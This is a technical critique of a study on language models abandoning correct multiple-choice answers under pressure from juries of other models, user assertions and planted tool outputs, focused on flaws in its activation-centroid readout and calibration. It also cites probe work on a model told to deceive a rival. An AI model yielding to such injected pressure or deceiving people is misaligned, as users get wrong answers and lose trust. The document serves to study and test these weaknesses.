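### Why yield and probe accuracy need not add up to 100%

Yield and probe accuracy need not add up to 100%, so they can't be read as the shares of questions lost and kept. They total 94.5% for the named jury but only 79.5% for direct user assertion. Under direct user assertion, then, on at least 20.5% of the questions the activation was no closer to the target than to the correct letter, but the last-layer probe still didn't pick the correct letter. For the strong jury in tool output without a consensus line, the total is 102%, so at least 2% of the questions counted both as a yield at layer 25 and as correct at the last layer.

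Part of the reason is that yield compares two letters, while the probe classifies among four. In the example, an activation on B's centroid counts as not yielding to A, but it would count as an error for a four-way probe.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also use different layers for the two measures, reading the yield at layer 25 and the probe accuracy at layer 32. They report that on these questions, under direct user assertion, the logit lens first shows the wrong answer ahead at layer 27. If so, layer 25 may be too early to detect some of the switches. The two classifiers also learn different directions from the same clean data. Running the nearest-of-four rule at layer 25 and the two-way comparison at layer 32 would show how much each difference contributes.

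### A distance measure described as a flip rate

Kumarappan and Mujoo's ICML abstract describes failures that "flip correct answers to incorrect at rates of 44-98%". Those endpoints match the LDA yields for direct user assertion and for the strong jury in tool output. Their appendix defines the tabulated yield as the distance comparison and calls it "a representational analogue of the behavioral wrong-answer rate". It doesn't count the letters the model produces.

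For the named jury, the looser description is probably close to accurate. The average probability of the correct letter fell by 0.764 under pressure, so it can't have been above 0.236 afterwards, and the output must have changed on most questions. For direct user assertion, the yield may understate how often the model stopped giving the correct answer. If the last-layer probe tracks the output, this happened on about 64.5% of the questions, well above 44%.

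Flips are easy to measure directly on suffixed prompts. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compares the model's probabilities for the option letters before and after the pressure to check whether the top letter has changed. The run that supplies the layer 25 activation also produces these probabilities, so reporting both measures would take almost no extra work.

The distinction matters for the central claim in *Not Just RLHF*, that instruction tuning and RLHF are not the main cause of models' vulnerability to pressure. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared models from four families before and after this training, under three kinds of pressure, using questions that both versions answered confidently. The base model, the version from before the training, yielded at least as often as the later version in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

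Three of those ten comparisons come from Gemma-2-9B. On the 246 questions that the base model answered confidently, its yields were 56.5% for the named jury, 50.0% for the anonymous jury and 56.9% for the jury in assistant turns. With that many questions, an uninformative readout would usually give between 44% and 56%. The base model may be that easy to sway, but yields this similar and this close to chance could also mean that the readout isn't working, as happened with unsuffixed prompts in Llama. A jury arguing for the correct answer would be a useful positive control, because a working readout should then give a yield near zero. The other seven comparisons still support Kumarappan and Mujoo's conclusion.

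### The case for centroids

Comparing distances to a few averages identifies a model's answer well on ordinary questions, though it may seem crude next to a trained classifier. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four models, including the same Llama, 2,256 factual questions that had 62 recurring answers (for example, which country a person is a citizen of). For each answer a model gave, Rana averaged the last-token activations from questions about half of the people, towns and other subjects, then tested these centroids on the other half. Late in the network, the nearest centroid matched the model's answer 86% to 94% of the time, compared with the 4% expected from guessing among countries.

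Rana's centroids also worked across types of question. In Llama, country centroids built from one type, such as citizenship, identified the answer to other types, such as where a film was made, about as well as centroids built from all types (91% against 94%). None of his prompts argued for an answer, so this is evidence about changes of subject and wording, not pressure.

He also used the rank of the correct answer's centroid as a score. When a model got an open question wrong, that rank helped predict whether it would choose correctly from four options, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.82. Yield does not capture this kind of information.

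In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for centroids. Their classes mark whether an answer is correct instead of which letter it has. They gave 11 models questions followed by a ready-made correct or incorrect answer and saved the activation at the last token. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, 817 questions about common misconceptions. They reduced the activations with partial least squares (PLS), which finds directions along which the activations vary strongly with the labels but, unlike LDA, doesn't divide by the variation within each class. Between two and eight dimensions worked best. In GPT-2, a probe's AUC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32.

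In an eight-dimensional PLS space, scoring by distance to two centroids came within 0.02 AUC of a trained linear probe in all nine models, and did at least as well in eight of them. More flexible rules gained little. In Qwen2-7B, quadratic discriminant analysis raised the score from 0.913 to 0.921, while using two centroids per class lowered it to 0.886. With 400 labelled examples, centroids scored 0.907 and logistic regression 0.894. Cho and colleagues infer that the classes differ mainly in their means, and a mean is easier to estimate than a boundary.

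This supports step 5 of the procedure more than step 2. When Cho and colleagues applied LDA to the full activations, its AUC was 7 to 22 points below that of five-dimensional PLS. They attribute the gap to LDA's sensitivity to differences between class covariances. A shortage of examples seems at least as likely, because in Qwen2-7B LDA reached 0.913 inside the eight-dimensional space and only 0.840 on the full activations. CleanLDA's directions are fitted in all 4,096 dimensions from 400 examples. Its task may be much easier, though, because the label is the letter the model is about to produce.

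Cho and colleagues also tested whether the models use the direction that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Pushing Qwen2-7B's activations one way or the other along it changed the error rate on TruthfulQA from 61% to 52%, while random directions made almost no difference. Removing the direction reduced detection to chance in all five models tested. Another method, which swaps parts of the activation between correct and incorrect examples, worked best with five or fewer dimensions.

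In Qwen2-7B, scoring activations by their distance to the centroids gave 0.93 on TruthfulQA, while asking the model whether the answer was true gave 0.48. On three more ordinary datasets the two methods did about equally well, so reading the model's activations was not always worthwhile.

The results were much worse when the data changed. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on average on three other question sets, where 0.5 is chance. Training on several datasets together raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models tested, but barely helped in the three GPT-2 models. Even within one dataset, a centroid detector's score for Qwen2-7B fell from 0.957 on ready-made answers to 0.688 on letters the model chose.

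Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on a fourth set, HaluEval, which is below chance, although probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98. The models were under no pressure, and the change of format was enough to make the old direction point the wrong way. So when a frozen probe falls below chance under pressure, as it did for Kumarappan and Mujoo, the drop alone doesn't show that the model has adopted the suggested answer. Counting how often the target is the nearest of the four centroids would be better evidence, because a reversal unrelated to the target should favour it over the other two wrong letters only by chance.

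## When the readout is taken at a different token position

Kumarappan and Mujoo fitted CleanLDA to activations taken right after "The correct answer is (". They also ran all 16 conditions without that phrase, took the activation at the point where the model's reply begins, and scored it with the same LDA. The yields were then all between 43.5% and 48.5%, whereas with the phrase they had ranged from 10.25% to 99.75%.

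| Condition | Suffixed yield, % | Unsuffixed yield with the same LDA, % |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output, weak | 99.75 | 46.25 |
| Assistant turns, weak | 93.00 | 48.50 |
| Named jury, strong | 75.75 | 46.25 |
| Assistant turns, weak, no consensus line | 46.00 | 43.50 |
| Direct user assertion | 44.00 | 47.00 |
| Anonymous perspectives, weak, no consensus line | 10.25 | 46.50 |

The full table implies a correlation of only about 0.07 between the two sets of scores. Kumarappan and Mujoo noticed the problem and call the flat scores an artifact.

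No single score would have revealed the problem. The weak jury in tool output without a consensus line has an unsuffixed yield of 45.50% (95% interval 40.75% to 50.75%), and the padded user assertion has a suffixed yield of 45.50% (95% interval 40.75% to 50.50%). The unsuffixed yield is close to meaningless, but it looks the same as the suffixed yield, which is a real measurement. The intervals can't distinguish them because they only estimate how much a score would change with a different sample of questions.

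### Why the scores collect just below 50%

The model is about to write a letter after the suffix, but usually not at the start of its reply. All the calibration prompts end with the same opening bracket, so the within-class covariance does not capture how activations differ between the two positions, and nothing in the fit makes the discriminant directions ignore that difference. Kumarappan and Mujoo say that the two kinds of activation occupy "disjoint regions of the residual stream", and that the old LDA therefore places all the activations taken without the suffix near the middle of the centroids.

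In the two-dimensional example, with centroids at A (2, 0), B (−2, 0), C (0, 2) and D (0, −2), suppose every activation lands at (0.3, 0.1), whatever the question or pressure. The distances are 1.70 to A, 1.92 to C, 2.12 to D and 2.30 to B. A question counts as a yield if its target is closer than its correct letter. This happens for none of the three possible targets if the correct letter is A, one if it is C, two if it is D and all three if it is B. That makes 6 of the 12 pairs of correct letter and target, so if the pairs are equally common, the score is 50% whatever the model does.

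Any other landing point, even one far outside the centroids, gives the same total (ignoring ties), because swapping the correct letter and the target always reverses the outcome. The flat scores are therefore consistent with the midpoint explanation but don't establish it.

They also don't show that the answer is missing from the unsuffixed activations. Suppose the change of position moves every clean activation in the example by (5, 1) and does nothing else. The four letters remain perfectly separated, but 5 of the 12 pairs count as yields when measured against the old centroids, which gives a score of 42% with no pressure. Subtracting the shift would return the score to zero.

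The published numbers suggest that each question's outcome was nearly fixed and that the condition hardly mattered, though confirming this would take the results for individual questions. If each of the 400 outcomes were an independent coin toss, the yields would vary between conditions with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The actual figure was 1.13 points, and 16 sets of coin tosses would agree that closely less than once in a thousand tries. One would expect variation of this size if about a fifth of the questions were coin tosses and the rest came out the same way every time.

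All 16 yields are also below 50%, and they average 45.9%. That would almost never happen with independent coin tosses, but it is unsurprising if the same questions fall on the same side each time.

The midpoint account may also explain the average of 45.9%, which gives the account some support. In the unsuffixed prompts, the final token is the same for every question, so a probe on the input to the first layer cannot tell the questions apart and can only guess the most common letter. Kumarappan and Mujoo report about 30.5% accuracy there, so presumably about 30.5% of the questions share one correct letter. The mean of all the calibration activations will tend to lie closest to that letter's centroid. If every unsuffixed activation landed on that mean, and the other three letters were equally common, the expected yield would be 46.3%. The match with 45.9% is suggestive but not conclusive,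 because the random choice of targets alone could move the score by a point or two.

### Other changes of position

Moving a probe to another token usually lowers its performance less than this. Sadeghi and Becker fitted directions for truthfulness and sentiment at the last token of a text in three models, then scored every token with the same directions and kept the highest score. The AUC fell in all six cases, by 0.04 to 0.10, but stayed above 0.86. Part of the loss probably comes from keeping the maximum, which lets a single wrongly scored token decide the result. When they averaged the activations over the tokens and refitted the directions to the averages, the AUC changed by less than 0.02 either way.

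Changing the token position made almost no difference in one case. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) uses activations between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply to predict how much Gemma-3-27B likes a task. Probes on the token that closes the user's turn and on the token that names the assistant's role reached peak correlations of 0.825 and 0.835. The two probes had nearly the same direction in the middle and late layers.

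This is reassuring about neighbouring tokens in the same header, but less so about a phrase that changes what the model will write next. A constant shift also leaves a correlation unchanged but can change the distance to a stored centroid, so CleanLDA could fail at a new position even if the directions that separate the letters were the same there.

A mismatch can also make a layer seem to lack information that it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that for one model, Nemotron3-49B, a probe was near chance at the last token in the middle and late layers. Averaging over tokens gave an AUC of about 0.3 in those layers, so the two classes did differ, but in the opposite direction from the calibration data.

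In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to a model's activations for one of nine numbered sentences, then trained a probe at the last token to identify which sentence it was. In OLMo 3 32B the probe was right 99.1% of the time. Frozen probes were less accurate when the text or numbering changed, but Rubin and colleagues say this drop does not mean the information was absent.

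### Refitting at the matching position

To test this, Kumarappan and Mujoo collected 400 clean activations without the suffix and fitted new probes at every layer and a new LDA at layer 25. Probe accuracy was 40.8% at layer 14, 79.5% at layer 19 and 78.8% at the last layer. So the letter can usually be read at the start of the reply, though less reliably than after the suffix, where they report 100% at layer 25. This fits the gap of about five points that Cappelletti and colleagues found between the same model's MMLU scores with and without an inserted phrase.

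They then used the new LDA on the experiment with four jurors in a user turn, where zero to four of the jurors argue for the wrong answer and the rest argue for the correct one.

| Jurors arguing for the wrong answer | Unsuffixed yield with refitted LDA, % | Suffixed yield, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.25 | below 13 |
| 1 | 19.75 | below 13 |
| 2 | 24.00 | below 13 |
| 3 | 36.25 | 12.75 |
| 4 | 68.00 | 80.25 |

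The yield now rises with every additional wrong juror, which is strong evidence that the mismatched LDA caused the flat scores. The row with no wrong jurors is a negative control, since nothing there pushes the model towards the target and a perfect readout should give close to zero. Its value of 8.25% is about what we would expect from an 80% accurate readout, which would misread one question in five. If its errors were spread evenly, about a third of them would favour the target.

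Kumarappan and Mujoo describe the jump in yield between three and four wrong jurors as preserved but attenuated, at 31.75 points without the suffix and 67.50 with it. This is correct, but with three wrong jurors the yield is almost three times as high without the suffix. Random misreading doesn't easily explain this. If the readout reversed 8.25% of the outcomes regardless of pressure, the suffixed yields of 12.75% and 80.25% would become about 19% and 75%, but the unsuffixed yields are 36.25% and 68.00%.

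The readout may make more errors when the prompt contains conflicting arguments, or the model may really be more swayed by three wrong jurors before the suffix forces it to choose a letter. The published yields can't distinguish between these explanations. The five values are also unstable, since refits on larger calibration sets changed them considerably.

The drawback of refitting is that the probe changes along with the activations it reads, so a difference between the two columns can come from either. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how large this effect can be, with position and model held fixed. The system prompt told Llama-3.1-8B a secret value of 0 or 1 and instructed it to deceive a rival who asked for it. For each of 14 wordings of the instruction, Jayabahu compared two probes. One was refitted on that wording's prompts from an ally, whom the model should answer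 truthfully, and the other was fitted on a reference wording and left unchanged.

For one wording, both probes were perfect on new ally prompts, but on the same set of rival prompts the refitted probe had an AUC of 0.080 for the true value and the frozen probe had an AUC of 0.986. Across all 14 wordings, AUCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for the refitted probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 for the frozen probe. High accuracy on clean prompts is therefore weak evidence that a refitted probe reads the right thing on other prompts.

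But refitting sometimes works better than freezing. On a task where the model had to work out the value instead of reading it, frozen directions fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both. The frozen LDA plainly doesn't work on the unsuffixed prompts, so refitting is clearly the better choice there, but it is safer to compare the refitted yields with each other than with the suffixed ones.

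Jayabahu also points out that counting tokens back from the end of the prompt doesn't give the same position in every model. The header that opens the reply is several tokens long in Llama and shorter in Gemma, so "three tokens before the end" can be a different kind of token in each. Defining the position by its role in the template, such as the last token of the header, avoids this.

### Conclusions that depend on the mismatched scores

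The methods section of *Not Just RLHF* describes the unsuffixed measurements as using refitted probes and a matching LDA. According to the appendix text that introduces the table of 16 conditions, however, Kumarappan and Mujoo used the matching LDA only for the four-juror experiment, and the table's unsuffixed column comes from the old LDA. Several of their conclusions use unsuffixed yields from outside the four-juror experiment.

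They say, for instance, that the unsuffixed measure is robust to contaminated jury texts, which accidentally argue for the correct answer. Excluding the 136 affected questions changed the named jury's unsuffixed yield only from 46.25% to 45.45%, while the suffixed yield rose from 75.75% to 85.23%. The caption of the table comparing these yields doesn't specify which LDA they used, but the 46.25% matches the figure in the 16-condition table, so it was almost certainly the old one. A score that barely responds to the jury can't respond to flaws in the jury's arguments either. If each question's outcome was fixed, dropping 136 questions would typically move the yield by one or two points, which is more than the 0.80 points it moved here.

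Kumarappan and Mujoo also conclude that the suffix has a larger effect on uncontaminated questions, because the gap between suffixed and unsuffixed yields grows from 29.5 to 39.8 points. But the gap grows because the suffixed yield rises while the unsuffixed yield stays at about 46%. Calculated the same way, the gap for the weak anonymous perspectives is −36.25 points, which would mean that the suffix protects the model. With the refitted LDA, the gap is 12.25 points for four wrong jurors and −23.5 points for three.

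The conclusion that matters most in practice is about defences. A system prompt telling the model to be skeptical of claims about what other models have said cut the named jury's suffixed yield from 75.75% to 10.75%. Without the suffix, it raised the yield by 0.25 points, a net difference of one question in 400. Kumarappan and Mujoo infer that the defence affects only the forced choice of a letter, not the underlying mechanism. They don't say which LDA produced the unsuffixed result, and the captions of their two defence tables don't make this clear, since both tables contain suffixed results. But the test isn't part of the four-juror experiment, so by their own description it must have used the old LDA. In that case, even a defence that worked perfectly would probably have shown no effect.

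The defence may still depend on the suffix, but this result is not evidence that it does. The result also doesn't change the separate finding, from prompts with the suffix, that the defence is weak against other attacks. The defence lowered yield by only 28 points when the jury's text ended with a bare assertion of the wrong answer, and by 14 points when that assertion appeared without a jury.

The problem also affects the comparison between the defence and the paper's preferred remedy, which is to add one juror who argues for the correct answer. The paper says that this remedy, unlike the defence, still works without the suffix. The evidence without the suffix comes from the four-juror experiment, where replacing one of four wrong jurors with a correct one lowers the yield from 68.00% to 36.25%. So the dissenting juror was scored with an LDA that responds to pressure, while the defence was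 apparently scored with one that doesn't. Scoring the defended prompts with the refitted LDA would make the comparison fair and need no new calibration data.

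## How the choice and number of calibration questions change the score

Without the suffix, the refitted LDA gave a yield of 68.00% for four wrong jurors, about 12 percentage points less than with it. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested whether 400 calibration questions were too few by enlarging the calibration set in steps to 2,000 and refitting each time. The probes improved, but the LDA readout got much worse.

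### The scaling experiment

The extra questions came from the original four subjects and MMLU's other humanities subjects, and had to pass the same confidence filter. For each number of questions, Kumarappan and Mujoo refitted the probes and the layer 25 LDA on clean prompts without the suffix. They measured probe accuracy by cross-validation, which tests each probe on questions left out of its training. For the LDA, they report the yield on the jury prompts when none of the four jurors argue for the wrong answer and when all four do.

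| Calibration questions | Probe accuracy at layer 14, % | Layer 19, % | Layer 25, % | Yield, no wrong jurors, % | Yield, four wrong jurors, % | Gap between yields, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 32.25 | 79.00 | 80.25 | 8.25 | 68.00 | 59.75 |
| 800 | 33.63 | 88.88 | 89.62 | 25.75 | 51.50 | 25.75 |
| 1,200 | 32.33 | 90.75 | 91.08 | 16.00 | 57.50 | 41.50 |
| 1,600 | 39.56 | 89.00 | 90.06 | 33.75 | 57.75 | 24.00 |
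| 2,000 | 41.10 | 88.35 | 89.25 | 38.50 | 49.25 | 10.75 |

The jury prompts are the same in every row and only the LDA changes, so the model's behaviour can't explain the differences. With 2,000 calibration questions, the LDA puts 38.50% of activations closer to the wrong target, even though all four jurors had argued for the correct answer.

Neither the rise in probe quality nor the fall in yield is monotonic, though Kumarappan and Mujoo describe both that way. Accuracy at layer 25 peaks at 1,200 questions. The yield for four wrong jurors falls 16.5 points in the first step, rises 6.25 over the next two, and then falls again. Each row seems to come from a single calibration sample, and the table has no intervals, so another draw of questions might change a yield by several points.

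Overall, both yields end up nearer to the 50% chance level, and the gap between them shrinks by more than four-fifths. The readout still works to some extent, because the remaining gap of 10.75 points is larger than sampling error would normally produce. With 400 questions, that error is about five points either way for each yield.

The table also compares classifiers tested on different inputs, since the probes were tested on clean questions and the LDA on jury prompts. Kumarappan and Mujoo don't report how well the LDA performs on new clean questions or how well the larger probes perform on jury prompts, so the table can't show that more data helps one method and hurts the other.

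### What changed besides the number of questions

The original four subjects had only about 608 suitable questions, so enlarging the calibration set beyond that meant adding questions from other subjects, which changed its composition as well as its size. The shares below assume that the larger sets kept the original 400 questions, as the paper's description implies.

| Calibration questions | From the original four subjects | Also used to measure yield | Questions per dimension |
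|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100% | 100% | 0.10 |
| 800 | 76% | 50% | 0.20 |
| 1,200 | 51% | 33% | 0.29 |
| 1,600 | 38% | 25% | 0.39 |
| 2,000 | 30% | 20% | 0.49 |

A difference in any of the three columns could have caused the loss. Kumarappan and Mujoo attribute it to the subjects. Nobody appears to have tested the other two explanations on these activations.

### Drift towards a broader population

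Kumarappan and Mujoo call the 400-question LDA "domain-matched, not data-starved". A centroid is an average over the calibration questions, so adding questions on other subjects moves it away from the region where the 400 test questions lie. They say that probes learn a more general rule for reading the letter and benefit from a wider range of questions.

An activation carries information about a question's subject as well as its answer. If activations for the test subjects differ from those for the broader pool by a constant offset, the comparison of distances could go wrong in the same way as after a change of token position, though on a smaller scale. The mix of answer letters could matter too. If B is the correct answer unusually often in one of the added subjects, the B centroid moves towards that subject, and closeness to the centroid partly measures topic. Adding more questions with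 the same mix of subjects and answer letters wouldn't remove either effect.

This explanation has some difficulties, however. Adding subjects also adds the variation between subjects to the within-class covariance, so a well-estimated LDA should correct for some of the drift. The timing also fits poorly, because most of the fall in the yield for four wrong jurors happened by 800 questions, when about three-quarters of the calibration set still came from the original subjects. Between 800 and 1,200 questions that share fell to about half, yet the gap between the two yields widened from 25.75 to 41.50 points.

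Kumarappan and Mujoo say that enlarging the pool shifts the centroids even within the original categories. They have no data on this, because they tested no pool size between 400 questions and 608, the point at which the original categories ran out of questions.

Their results on other subjects may also be evidence against drift. On 200 STEM questions with the suffix, the yield was 74.5% for the named jury (75.75% for humanities) and 98.0% for a jury in assistant turns (97.75% for humanities). If they scored the STEM questions with the humanities centroids, a much larger change of subject barely affected the yield. But they don't say whether they refitted the LDA for STEM, and the suffix makes the letter far easier to read. Rana's country centroids worked on types of question they had not been built from, which suggests that centroids can still work after a change of subject when nothing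 else changes.

### Questions that appear in both the fit and the test

The 400 questions used to measure yield are also calibration questions, so the LDA may have partly memorised them.

Two classes are enough to see how this affects the score. Code them as y = +1 and y = −1. When there are fewer questions than dimensions, there is almost always a direction v and a constant b for which

vᵀxᵢ + b = yᵢ

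holds exactly for every calibration question. Now write the activation under pressure as the clean activation plus a change, xᵢ + dᵢ. Its score is

vᵀ(xᵢ + dᵢ) + b = yᵢ + vᵀdᵢ

Unlike a new question, this question is therefore guaranteed to start with a perfect score for the correct answer, even if v captures nothing general about the letter, and only the change can alter that score.

This could make the readout look better than it is when no jurors are wrong, where the yield is 8.25%, but it can't explain the whole table. The head start always favours the correct letter, so both yields should rise if it weakened as the calibration set grew. Instead, the yield with four wrong jurors fell by almost 19 points.

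### The peaking of pseudo-inverse LDA

Extra data can make a classifier worse even when all of it comes from the right population. How often this happens depends heavily on the classifier. In *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of how classifiers' errors change with sample size, 5.7% of the curves for a linear support vector machine are ill-behaved, compared with 58.1% for one with a sigmoid kernel.

LDA with a pseudo-inverse is the oldest known case of peaking, first observed in 1989 according to *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022). In peaking, the error first falls as the number of examples grows, then rises to a maximum when there are about as many examples as dimensions, and then falls again. For Llama's activations, that maximum would be at roughly 4,096 questions, about twice the size of the largest calibration set.

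Raudys and Duin (1998) attributed the peak to three effects of adding examples, an analysis restated in *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning* (Krijthe and Loog, 2016). Two of the effects reduce the error. More examples improve the estimates of the class means, and they let the classifier use more dimensions, since a pseudo-inverse discards every direction in which the sample doesn't vary. The third effect increases the error, because each new dimension adds another variance to estimate. The smallest variances are the hardest to estimate, and LDA divides by them, so a small mistake can give a useless direction a very large weight.

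Krijthe and Loog checked this in a simulation. When they added two examples and let the number of usable dimensions grow, the error tended to increase as the sample size neared the dimension. Adding two examples tended to reduce the error when they held the number of dimensions fixed, so the added dimensions seem to cause the increase.

It is less clear that the damage should appear by 2,000 questions. Krijthe and Loog's model has two Gaussian classes of equal size, with the same variance in every direction and means that are δ standard deviations apart. Let c be the number of examples divided by the number of dimensions, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. A large-sample calculation for that model, using the pseudo-inverse of the within-class covariance, gives

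error ≈ Φ(−Δ), with Δ = (δ²/2) × c√(1 − c) / √(cδ² + 4)

The error is lowest when c is between one-half and two-thirds, depending on δ. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 2,050 to 2,730 questions. All five calibration sets are smaller than this, so the model predicts that performance on new questions will improve steadily as the calibration set grows, but Kumarappan and Mujoo found that it got worse.

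Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which could make a pseudo-inverse start to fail with fewer examples. Loog and Viering note that a learning curve can have several peaks before the number of examples reaches the number of dimensions. *Intrinsic Dimensionality and Small Sample Properties of Classifiers* finds that the error of standard Fisher discriminants depends on the full number of dimensions, even for data that mostly vary along a few. But that result is for samples large enough to invert the covariance, so it doesn't settle the sample size at which a pseudo-inverse starts to fail.

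### Peaking on questions the fit has already seen

Peaking fits the table better when combined with the shared questions. Loog and Viering define the pseudo-Fisher discriminant as the shortest v that minimises the squared error, and with fewer questions than dimensions this v satisfies the equation above exactly. Each added question is another condition v must meet, and adding conditions can lengthen the shortest solution but never shorten it. The head start stays at exactly one unit, while the random part of vᵀdᵢ grows with the length of v. Both yields would then drift towards 50% without improving first.

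A rough calculation suggests that the effect is large enough to matter. If activations were pure noise of equal variance in every direction, the squared length of v would be proportional to n/(4,096 − n), where n is the number of questions. Going from 400 to 2,000 questions would then make v about three times as long. If we start from the yield of 8.25% at 400 questions and treat the jury's effect as random with respect to v, the predicted yields at the four larger sizes are 18%, 24%, 28% and 32%. The observed yields are 25.75%, 16.00%, 33.75% and 38.50%.

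The agreement is loose, and the calculation rests on crude assumptions. It also applies only to this form of LDA, or to one with a vanishing ridge term. A fit that uses the pseudo-inverse of the within-class covariance, as scikit-learn's default solver roughly does, doesn't place every calibration question exactly on its centroid.

Kumarappan and Mujoo don't state which solver they used or whether they applied shrinkage, but their paper links to code that should show both. If they used substantial shrinkage, peaking is an unlikely explanation and drift is a better one.

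### Whether the smallest calibration set is the right one

Kumarappan and Mujoo treat the 400-question fit as the trustworthy one and the larger fits as degraded versions of it. Statistical theory gives some reason to distrust the small fit as well. In *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, Bickel and Levina (2004) proved that, for two Gaussian classes, the worst-case error of LDA with a pseudo-inverse tends to 50% when the number of dimensions grows much faster than the number of examples.

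This result doesn't explain why the score got worse, because adding questions moves away from the limit they studied. It also applies to the hardest problems in a broad class, and reading a letter may be an easy one. But it means that a fit to a small sample in thousands of dimensions needs to be backed by evidence that it works on new questions, and Kumarappan and Mujoo report that evidence only for the probes.

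Bickel and Levina also offer an alternative called the independence rule, or naive Bayes, which keeps the variance of each coordinate and ignores all correlations. It requires estimating 4,096 variances instead of millions of covariances. It performed much better than the Fisher rule on a leukaemia dataset they discuss, but its worst-case error also tends to 50% if every coordinate has the same positive correlation with all the others. Activations could well be strongly correlated in some way, so the independence rule would be a useful comparison but not an automatic replacement.

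### Tests that would separate the explanations

Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment has already produced most of the activations needed to test these explanations. The simplest test is to score each question with an LDA fitted without it, for example by dividing the 400 questions into ten groups and leaving out one group at a time. If the shared questions make the readout look better than it is, the yield with no wrong jurors should rise well above 8.25%. If drift is the whole explanation, the yield should hardly change, because the remaining questions come from the same subjects.

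A test for drift has to change the subjects while keeping the number of questions fixed. The larger calibration sets contain about 208 questions from the original four subjects that are not among the 400 used for yield. Fitting one LDA to those 208 and another to 208 questions from the added subjects would give two readouts with the same sample size and no overlap with those 400. If the second readout did much worse, that would be strong evidence for drift.

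A larger sample from the original subjects would test the effect of changing only the number of questions. MMLU has only about 608 suitable questions, so the additional history, philosophy and government questions would have to come from elsewhere. If Kumarappan and Mujoo's account is right, the readout should hold steady or improve with the larger sample. If it got worse, the problem would lie in the estimator.

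Refitting with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage at all five sizes would address peaking. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) provides good evidence that shrinkage helps at this scale. Qu classified texts from their embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise each text, using a few labelled examples per class. With 4,096-dimensional embeddings from the model E5-Mistral, LDA with shrinkage beat both a tuned linear probe and a nearest-centroid rule in all 16 settings. The advantage depended on the embedding model as well as the number of dimensions, so it may not carry over to Llama's activations.

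Qu's work also shows how much an unreported solver can matter. He studied a family of methods related to LDA and found that a truncated pseudo-inverse removed exactly the part of the data that contained the differences between classes. He confirmed this on both embeddings and residual-stream activations. With truncation, accuracy changed by up to 12 percentage points depending on how many processor threads the software used, and by 57 points for one method in the family. Qu had originally used a small ridge term, but he mistook its results for a fault and replaced it with truncation.

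If shrinkage kept the two yields apart at 2,000 questions, the result would still be hard to interpret. Shrinkage also limits how much the fit can memorise and makes the score less sensitive to small offsets, so it could help under any of the three explanations. Changing the number of dimensions would be a more specific test. With the activations randomly projected to 500 dimensions, peaking should be worst near 500 questions, and the readout should recover by 2,000. Drift would not explain that recovery.

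Kumarappan and Mujoo enlarged the calibration set only for the unsuffixed prompts. The same checks would be worth running on the suffixed prompts, because the paper's main results depend on them. With the suffix, the yield stayed at 0% when juries of four, five or six all argued for the correct answer in assistant turns. The suffixed scores are therefore probably more robust, but they also come from an LDA fitted to the same 400 questions that it scores.

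### Clean margins and vulnerability

Reusing the calibration questions also weakens the finding that a subject's mean clean margin doesn't predict its mean yield (r = −0.074). The correlation also comes from only four subjects. Its usual 95% interval runs from about −0.97 to 0.96, so the data are compatible with nearly any relationship.

The margins also appear to be computed on the same questions used to fit the probe. The probe accuracy reported beside them is 100% in every subject, which is easy to reach on training data. The fit pulls calibration activations towards their own centroids, so the margins would then mostly measure the distances between centroids, which are the same for every subject. This could be why the four means differ by only 0.8 on a scale of about 20.

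Kumarappan and Mujoo report a mean clean probability of the correct answer of 0.425 to 0.443 across subjects, which is hard to reconcile with their requirement that every question exceed 0.8 to enter the pool. They may have measured the mean at an intermediate layer or without the suffix, but they don't say.

Philosophy has the highest average yield, but the model may not be generally more vulnerable on that subject. In a separate test where a single user asserted the wrong answer, the yield was 38.0% on 50 philosophy questions and 44.0% on the full humanities pool. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the model is easier to manipulate on philosophy under this kind of pressure.

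A better test would use individual questions instead of subject averages. Kumarappan and Mujoo could compute the margin of each of the 400 questions with an LDA fitted without that question, then check whether the margin predicts yielding. 400 points would be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.1. Ni and Zou give some reason to expect a correlation, noting that models are more easily swayed on questions they are unsure of, though the 0.8 filter has already removed the questions on which the model was least certain.

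## When the surrounding context moves or reverses the classes

An activation from a pressured prompt follows several sentences of argument that the calibration prompts did not contain. This difference remains even if we read the activation at the right token and use centroids from the right subjects. The extra text can shift every activation in the same way, whatever the answer, and can change what a direction in the discriminant space means.

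### A shift that all questions share

For question i, with correct letter y and wrong target w, the change in position under pressure can be split into three parts:

z(pressured) − z(clean) = s + a(y, w) + eᵢ

The common shift s is the same for every question. It could come from the length of the prompt, the presence of other models or the wording of the template. Yield should measure the answer-specific part a(y, w), which depends on the two letters. If the model fully adopted the target, a(y, w) would move the activation from centroid c_y to centroid c_w, so it would equal c_w − c_y. The remainder eᵢ varies from question to question.

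Yield mixes these parts. In the two-dimensional example, with centroids at A (2, 0), B (−2, 0), C (0, 2) and D (0, −2), suppose that pressure adds (1.5, 1.5) to every activation and has no effect on the answer. If D is correct, the activation moves from (0, −2) to (1.5, −0.5), which is 2.12 from D's centroid and only 0.71 from A's. If the target is A, the question counts as a yield. The same happens when B is correct and C is the target. The other 10 pairs of correct and target letters produce no yields, so the yield is 17% with no answer-specific change. Subtracting (1.5, 1.5) from every activation returns the yield to zero.

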